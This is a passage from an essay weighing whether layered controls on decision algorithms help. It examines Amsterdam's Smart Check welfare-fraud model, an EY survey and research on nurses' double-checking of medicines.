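These are correlations, and a company that is already growing can more easily afford monitoring. EY also sells AI assurance, so it benefits if executives believe that controls pay for themselves. More importantly, the survey measured what happened to companies, not to the people their systems affected. A benefits office, for example, could save money by wrongly refusing claims. The teams at the streaming company could at least name changes that made their products fairer to musicians or listeners.

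The same survey also found that companies had, on average, already adopted seven of the nine measures EY asked about, yet 99% reported losing money because of AI risks. The losses might have been larger without the measures, so this doesn't show that the measures failed. But with both adoption and losses so common, the survey can't show which combination of measures works. EY also asked the executives to match five risks with suitable controls, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Executives who can't identify the right control for a risk may not reliably judge whether a set of controls is working.

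### Amsterdam's welfare experiment

The most detailed evidence comes from a program very similar to the one at the benefits office. In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers already made these decisions, but more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share that uncovered real errors. It predicted savings of €2.4 million a year.

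The Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam officials therefore had good reason to be careful. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes what the city did next.

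The city used almost every control available. According to *Researchworthiness*, the project's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city carried out separate impact assessments for data protection, human rights and AI in general. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see which facts led to a score. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Staff were to check every flagged application before a full investigation, and to be trained not to trust the model too much. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

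City staff first presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop some that could cause bias, including age. In March 2022, however, it called for an end to the whole experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. The council had only an advisory role, and the city continued the experiment.

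#### The bias test

Staff then tried the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on several measures, including these three:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
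| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the measure in the top row because it wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be investigated pointlessly. If the city had counted only applicants with nothing to investigate, the difference would have been 70%. On the measure in the bottom row, Dutch applicants fared worse.

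The test also showed that applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged, and that the model wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a decision. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

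To repair the model, staff gave less weight in training to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made serious errors, and more to those in which they had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

But the repair made the model worse for full-time parents. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, they were already more likely than others to be flagged, and the difference grew. The city didn't notice because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of a related problem. A model can treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, for example, and testing one characteristic at a time won't reveal this.

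#### The live pilot

In summer 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports can explain the extra flags. More than half of the cases used to train the model had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the model's scores greatly overstated how many people needed investigation. A higher threshold for flagging people would have dealt with this. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, or 22% more women than men. A gap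 at least that large would appear in about one pilot in five even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men.

The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. According to the joint investigation, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports, in its own description of its methods, says that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If that second account is right, the city had to compare the pilot with caseworkers' earlier results, and the applicants may have changed in the meantime.

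The project team wanted about another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, instead told the city council in November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a model with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions mounting political pressure. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

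#### What each control contributed

| Control | What it found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Three impact assessments | Remaining risks, which the register entry doesn't list | The project continued |
| Data protection officer, Personal Data Commission, Deloitte | Each approved the project | The project continued |
| Participation Council | Unsuitable variables; objections to the whole idea | The city dropped some variables and continued |
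| Outside adviser | Bias that tests of single groups could miss | The project continued |
| Bias test | Bias against non-Western applicants and men | The city corrected for nationality |
| Live pilot | Too many flags, no gain in accuracy, reversed bias | Groot Wassink stopped the project |
| Journalists' audit | Bias against parents | The journalists published it after the project had ended |

Amsterdam's experience gives some support for layering controls. The bias test found a fault before it could affect anyone, and the pilot found faults that the bias test had missed. The pilot found them because it produced new information, whereas everyone who approved the project earlier had to rely on plans and past cases. A pilot alone might have found all of these faults, but it would have exposed real applicants to the unrepaired model.

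The case is less encouraging about approvals based mainly on documents. No published account credits any of them with stopping or substantially changing the model, although they may have led to unreported improvements. Explainability made the model easier to examine, but the city found the bias by counting wrongful flags. The council that objected most strongly had no power to stop the project. If it had held a veto, the city would have avoided the failed pilot and saved at least some of the money, but would never have learned how the model performed.

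Rotterdam provides a rough comparison with Amsterdam. It also used an algorithm to detect welfare fraud, but told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Journalists found bias against women, parents and people who weren't native Dutch speakers, and the city eventually suspended the system. Amsterdam discovered its own problems after a short pilot. But it started that pilot after the childcare scandal and while journalists were already asking for its files, so its extra controls may not be the only reason it stopped sooner.

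Stopping the model also didn't make the process fair. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis wrongly investigated women and Dutch nationals more often. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. A fair test of layered controls would therefore have to count both the harm a rejected system would have done and the harm that occurs under its replacement.

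The public record is also out of date. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still contains the claims that it treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects applications better than staff do. The entry includes none of the pilot's results, so an official in another city who read only the entry might decide to build the same kind of model.

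### Second checks in hospitals

Hospitals have better data on whether a second check catches what the first one missed. Many require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. Nurses give thousands of doses, and an observer can compare each one with the doctor's order.

The evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors is surprisingly weak. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues (2019) found 13 studies, of which three were of high quality, and only one of those three showed a reduction in errors. They concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether two checks are better than one, partly because most of the comparisons didn't establish whether the nurses had checked independently.

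An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, did favour having a second nurse check. It found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two, a fall of 29%. If the second nurse had independently caught 70% of the errors left after the first check, the rate would have fallen to about 0.9. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that the improvement they found was large enough to matter to patients.

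Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, suggest why the benefit is so small. They observed nurses giving medicines to children in hospital, where a rule required double-checking. The nurses nearly always double-checked, but rarely independently. Most checks were "primed", meaning that the second nurse already had information from the first that could influence the check. Primed checks reduced neither the number nor the severity of errors compared with a single check.

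Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. If the checks in the older comparison had taken as long, nurses would have spent about 124 hours for each error they prevented. That could be worthwhile for a drug that kills at the wrong dose, but probably not for a mild painkiller.

Two nurses can also check a step together and both miss the mistake in it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers observed staff treating children in simulated emergencies. When the nurses double-checked, they could still have corrected 29 errors that had already occurred, but all 29 reached the simulated patients. In 14 cases, the check covered the step containing the error, but neither nurse recognised it.

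The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, still supports selective use of independent double checks. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* agrees that good studies are scarce but argues that hospitals should keep using the checks in this way. This is reasonable, since a trial of primed checks can't show that independent ones fail. But independence is hard to achieve on a busy ward. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of why nurses skip the procedure, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. It also warns that a record of a completed check doesn't prove that the check was independent.

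Other medical research compares programmes with several parts to programmes with one. *Are multifaceted interventions more effective than single-component interventions* (Squires, Sullivan and colleagues, 2014) examined 25 reviews of efforts to change how health workers behave, such as persuading doctors to prescribe fewer antibiotics. It found no compelling evidence that combinations work better. One of the reviews analysed 208 studies and found no relationship between the number of parts and the size of the effect. Of the eight reviews that compared the two approaches directly, four favoured combinations and four found mixed results or no general advantage.

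Another of those reviews covered computer reminders for doctors. Reminders alone improved care by a median of 5.7% compared with usual practice, but adding them to other measures improved it by only a further 1.9%. A control that works well by itself may therefore add much less when others are already in place.

Combined controls sometimes coincide with better results. A children's ward in Turkey introduced five changes together, including warning signs, armbands for nurses who were preparing medicines, and more nurses per patient. *Interventions to Reduce Medication Dispensing, Administration, and Monitoring Errors* reports that errors fell from 28.2% of observed doses to 21.4%. But the ward had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the improvement. If the changes caused it, the extra nurses may have mattered more than the armbands and signs.

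Redesigning the work may be more reliable than adding another checker. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* describes two multi-hospital Australian studies in which electronic systems for managing medicines modestly reduced errors. The equivalent at the benefits office would be to keep paying claimants during fraud checks.

### How far the medical evidence applies to AI

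An impact assessment and an audit use different evidence at different times, so they have a better chance of catching different failures than two nurses who check the same dose against the same order within minutes of each other. The studies of health workers' behaviour are even less relevant to the benefits office's problem, because reminders and training courses are meant to persuade someone to act, whereas an auditor is meant to notice what the project team missed. Those studies are more relevant to an office that wants to combine staff training with guidance on how to use the ranking. None of this research shows that layered controls on AI don't work.

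The lesson about primed checks applies more directly. A rule can make people do a second check without making them think independently. If the ethics panel reads that a four-week delay is a "minor impact" before discussing it, the panel is primed in much the same way as the second nurse. The office could give the panel the facts first and the project team's ratings later. This would cost almost nothing, unlike a new committee, which might be expensive.

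The benefits office could also run its own experiment without finding 400 similar systems. It could randomly split 1,000 flagged claims that one investigator has already reviewed into two groups. A second investigator would see the first one's conclusion before reading the file in one group, and only the file in the other. Senior staff who didn't know which group a claim belonged to would then settle every disagreement and check a random sample of the claims on which both investigators agreed. Within a few months, the office would know how many mistakes a second reader catches, and how many more she catches when she hasn't seen the first conclusion.
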